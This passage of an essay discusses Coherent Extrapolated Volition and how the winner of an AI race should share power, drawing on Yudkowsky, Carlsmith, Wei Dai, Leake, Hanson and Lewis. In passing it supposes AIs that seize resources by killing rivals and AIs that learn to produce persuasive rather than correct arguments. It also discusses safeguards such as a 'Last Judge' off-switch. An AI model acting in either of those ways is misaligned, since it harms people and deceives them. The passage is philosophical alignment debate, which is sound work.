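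These conditions can change a person's wishes a great deal. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve and sincerely believes he is protecting others, but the AI can see that he acts from hatred, thinks hatred never justifies killing, and wants to be rid of his hatred. The AI would conclude that his volition doesn't include the murder. The condition about growing up together is there because people's moral views develop partly through living and arguing with one another.

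Yudkowsky thinks it would be dangerous for people to treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. The valley's elders could make the same claim about the girls, since they think the girls will be grateful once they are wiser. Yudkowsky believes an AI calls for different precautions, but his proposal depends on the AI being much better than any politician at guessing what people would come to want.

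### What happens where people disagree

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Strong and settled wishes would count for more, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant, wiser selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have.

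Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, contrasts a machine that would turn people into paperclips with a choice of pizza toppings. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop the machine, but people would still disagree about toppings, so the AI should intervene only against the machine. If the AI found no agreement on anything, Yudkowsky would want it to stop safely instead of guessing.

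He intended CEV as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with a constitution, another kind of AI, or nothing at all. For this reason he rejected a system that gave each person their own wish. People could move from a collective process to an individual one if they wanted to, but a system that let each person decide only for themselves would have no way to change its own rules, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first try.

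CEV also has no bill of rights. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to be kind, even after reflection. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. That rule would allow the simulated valley in the basement. He admitted that CEV doesn't prevent this, but he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also thought that programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would themselves be taking over the world. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off but not edit its plans.

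The safeguard protects the people in the basement only if the judge cares about them. Arbital's account is more hopeful because its AI would consider how strongly people feel. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with such a powerful AI, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But much depends on how the AI weighs strong feelings, since cruel people can have them too.

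In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one method, based on Bostrom's idea of a parliament of moral views. In this method, the parties bargain in the knowledge that if they fail to agree, a person chosen at random will become dictator. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. Then failing to agree is worth

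0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to everyone else, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the cruel 1% all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky accepts that this rules the method out. A safer starting point would be one in which nobody may torture anyone if the talks fail, but whoever chooses it has already written one right into the system.

### Why the builders should include everyone else

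Yudkowsky's first reason for including all of humanity is that programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. He then imagines that al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build the AI, and that they are skilled, sincere and afraid of making a terrible mistake. They would ignore an atheist American's advice to adopt his values, just as he would ignore advice to implement the Qur'an. But both sides might accept advice to distrust their present opinions and extrapolate everyone's wishes, so Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow it himself.

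He also wanted to remove a motive for fighting over the AI. Arbital's account compares the problem to two scientists disagreeing about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program his or her own figure into an AI, but both might let the AI run the experiment. Similarly, before anyone knows what the AI will conclude, Alice has little hope of persuading Carol that it should extrapolate only Alice's wishes, so the obvious compromise is to include everyone.

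This argument about conflict is useful before the race is over, but it carries little weight for a country that has already disarmed everyone. The argument about the al-Qaeda programmers still applies if the country is willing to hold itself to a rule it would have wanted its rivals to follow.

Carlsmith asks why both arguments include anyone besides the programmers from the start. If the programmers really value fairness, an AI that extrapolated only their wishes should discover this and treat everyone fairly. He answers that people can't undo some choices. If a man whose mother is drowning stops to ask a genie what he should do, he may learn a minute later that he should have saved her. Likewise, people who take over the world to find out whether they should may learn too late that they shouldn't have.

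### Whether AIs with other values should count

Yudkowsky's CEV begins with humans. Carlsmith asks what the programmers should do if they already share the world with AIs that are moral patients, are at least as intelligent as people, and have very different values. He thinks the reasons for including all of humanity would plausibly apply to these AIs too. Leaving them out because they aren't human would be prejudice in favour of one's own species. The programmers might object that the AIs' values would make the future worse, but they could say the same about many humans, and eventually about everyone but themselves.

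His argument covers only AIs that already exist, so it doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to build a billion paperclip-lovers so that they can have a say. Yudkowsky's main advice in 2008 was to avoid creating AIs that are moral patients with different values until people are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but worries that this won't be enough.

Anyone who can copy minds could also try to win by making more voters. Tamsin Leake, replying to Carlsmith, suggests giving moral patients the influence they would have had if everyone had played fair, whatever power they hold now. An AI that wanted paperclips and murdered its rivals would still get some, but no more than if it had left them alone. The same rule would limit a human dictator. This removes the reward for conquest, though someone still has to decide what would have happened if everyone had played fair. For copies, a simpler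 rule would be to count only minds that existed before anyone announced the plan for sharing influence.

Yudkowsky instead suggested starting with the humans alive today and deciding, based on their extrapolated wishes, whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. The same procedure could admit AIs later. But the excluded would have to rely on the generosity of those already included, and the rest of humanity would hardly accept that arrangement if only the programmers were included at first.

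### Keeping power until the answer is known

In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai defends caution about including AIs. He asks readers to imagine that our descendants become superb philosophers, study morality for millions of years and find the right answer, but control only a small part of the universe because AIs with other values have the rest. He would rather keep the resources for now, since people can hand them over later if that turns out to be right. His argument relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows enough to make it well.

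Carlsmith replies that the builders could use the same argument against the rest of humanity. They could keep everything, work out their own values at leisure, and share the world later if those values favored sharing. Someone who rejects this argument from the builders needs a further reason to accept it from humanity as a whole.

Wei Dai gives two reasons for the builders not to keep all the power. The first is that other people won't trust them to stay uncorrupted, to reflect well, or to share power at the end, so keeping all of it invites conflict. He adds that CEV is partly an attempt to avoid taking power away from people, whereas Carlsmith is talking about giving AIs more power than they have. The second reason is that the builders should distrust themselves. He says individuals and small groups who try to solve morality alone have a poor record, because they tend to become wildly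 overconfident or get stuck. In his view, humanity as a whole is arguably the only group that has shown it can keep making progress in philosophy.

The point about conflict depends on who can still fight. If the AIs are strong enough to resist, they have as much reason to distrust humans as people have to distrust the builders. If they are powerless, they can't start a conflict, but neither could the rest of humanity once the builders had won. Self-distrust is the stronger reason because it applies even after a complete victory. But on its own, it supports consulting many people more clearly than it supports giving them power. A winner could consult everyone and still keep control, although people who depend on the winner for everything may be afraid to disagree.

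Leake thinks a trustworthy group could start CEV with only its own wishes and defer to others from inside the process. Wei Dai answers that the group may no longer want to defer by then, and that many seemingly idealistic people have refused to give up power once they had it. If the group is sure it would defer later, it might as well defer now.

A simple calculation, which is not from their exchange, shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that sharing is right, and *r* the chance that a winner who ought to share later will still be willing to. Suppose that keeping power wrongly is as bad as sharing it wrongly, and that nobody can reverse a decision to share. A winner who waits ends up doing the right thing with probability 1 − *p* + *pr*, and one who shares now does so with probability *p*. Waiting is better only if

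*p* < 1/(2 − *r*).

If the winner is certain to stay willing to share, waiting is always at least as good as sharing now. If there is only an even chance that it will stay willing, it should share now whenever it is more than about 67% sure that sharing is right. Option value is therefore a good argument for waiting when people can trust their future selves, but it is much weaker for people who have just acquired absolute power.

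Another commenter, mishka, asks why humans should be more likely than AIs to find the right morality. If AIs might be better philosophers, excluding them could also close off the best outcome. Wei Dai said in 2024 that humans have a record of progress that AIs lack, and that an AI might learn to produce persuasive arguments instead of correct ones, but that he would reconsider if the evidence changed. He also thinks morality may be partly subjective, in which case even excellent AI philosophers could reach conclusions that are right for them but not for us. That would give humans and AIs the same reason to keep some resources for themselves.

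### Treating successors as enemies

The American economist Robin Hanson criticises any wish to control what later minds will value. Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism*, from the same series, describes Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat future AIs as outsiders because the AIs' values will differ from ours. Hanson replies that future humans' values will probably differ too.

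Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible, but he thinks Hanson has identified a real problem. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, so a future optimised hard for slightly wrong values could be almost worthless. If people lost the capacity for boredom, for example, they might replay one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with such a future. If small differences are this dangerous, most humans may threaten one another's values nearly as much as an AI does. A person who took the idea to its limit would trust only her present self, because by next month she might have read a book and changed her mind.

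Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. Carlsmith says we should be wary of judging others by how much we would like a universe that they alone had optimised. Hardly anyone would pass that test, so it is a bad way to decide who gets a share of power. But Hanson's comparison of AIs with descendants is limited, because a grandchild with strange tastes usually waits for her inheritance. People may resist an AI that would kill them for its inheritance without objecting to its tastes.

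In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith compares CEV's programmers to the "conditioners" whom the British writer C. S. Lewis feared. Lewis imagined a generation with enough scientific power to decide what all later generations would value. He compared these conditioners to a poultry-keeper who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about, and teachers who believe that an objective morality binds them as well as their pupils to old birds teaching young ones to fly. He thought that without this belief, anyone who shaped other people's values would be a tyrant.

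Extrapolating everyone's wishes doesn't fully answer him, because the people alive today are probably a tiny fraction of those who will live with the result. But belief in an objective morality is a poor protection against tyranny, since the rulers who forced Calvinism on their neighbours firmly believed in one. People who build AIs also can't entirely avoid shaping values because, as Carlsmith observes, an AI has no natural character that its makers could leave alone. They can still choose how much to settle in advance. For example, a ban on torture leaves later generations far freer than a plan for the best use of every galaxy.

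### What AI developers and their researchers propose

Some people at the leading AI companies want to avoid a single winner. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for "many legitimate centers of oversight rather than one institutional or moral chokepoint". They include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The paper proposes AI that helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm, but it is a research agenda and doesn't commit the companies to anything.

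They worry that under their own proposal, an AI that tries to improve people's lives could push everyone towards its designers' idea of a good life, so they would let users and communities choose what the AI should help them become. A user consents to guidance when she asks for help keeping to her own long-term goals, but not when a company imposes goals on her. This works well for an adult choosing for herself. In the valley, though, the community and the user might want opposite things, since the elders could choose an AI that taught the girls to obey.

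In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A model that reliably followed this rule would make a takeover harder, because the plotters would need to find other help. But the company can revise the document and train a new model, and people who seize power usually believe, or at least say, that they are doing so legitimately.

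### A cruel minority and a harmless one

The country has won and must now decide what to do about two small groups. The elders want to keep marrying off girls and beating runaways. The paperclip sect wants only to make paperclips with whatever it owns.

| The winner's choice | The elders | The paperclip sect |
|---|---|---|
| Impose its own values | The abuse ends, and so may harmless parts of their religion | Loses a way of life that hurts nobody |
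| Share resources without conditions | Can abuse far more girls than before | Makes more paperclips |
| Share, but forbid harming unwilling people | Keep their religion and a share, but must stop the abuse | Makes more paperclips |
| Wait and change nothing | Go on abusing girls during the delay | Loses little if its share is still there later |
| Follow CEV | Must stop if enough people would strongly object on reflection | Can carry on unless enough people would strongly object |

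If the winner imposes its values on everyone, it treats the two groups alike, although only one of them has victims. Sharing unconditionally also treats them alike, and it does more damage as the winner gets richer. For example, if the elders received a galaxy, they could found a million valleys.

CEV would probably treat both groups well if people turn out to be kind on reflection. But it makes preventing things easier than bringing them about, which helps people with meddling preferences as well as people who want to protect the girls. A large group that hated the sight of paperclips might be able to stop the sect. Arbital's account suggests why this may not happen. It describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are good, until he sees how much of this wish comes from bitterness towards the people who wear them. If most meddling preferences are like his, they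 will fade on reflection. Some may be sincere, though, so CEV wouldn't be very reliable protection for harmless people whom many others strongly dislike.

Sharing on condition that nobody harms unwilling people gives the best result for both groups in this example. This condition follows Carlsmith's distinction between paperclips and torture chambers. That distinction isn't neutral, so the country would still be imposing part of its view of how people should live, but much less than the whole.

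The country should delay mainly the decisions that nobody could reverse. It can leave distant galaxies unclaimed for a century and lose little, while it learns more about which minds matter and what they want. But it should stop the abuse of the girls now, because they can't wait that long.

The group would still hold all the power during that century, and its leaders might come to like that power. If they mean to share it, they could start by giving other groups enough control over the machine that nobody could use it without those groups' consent. The elders' daughters should also get a say, probably before the elders do.
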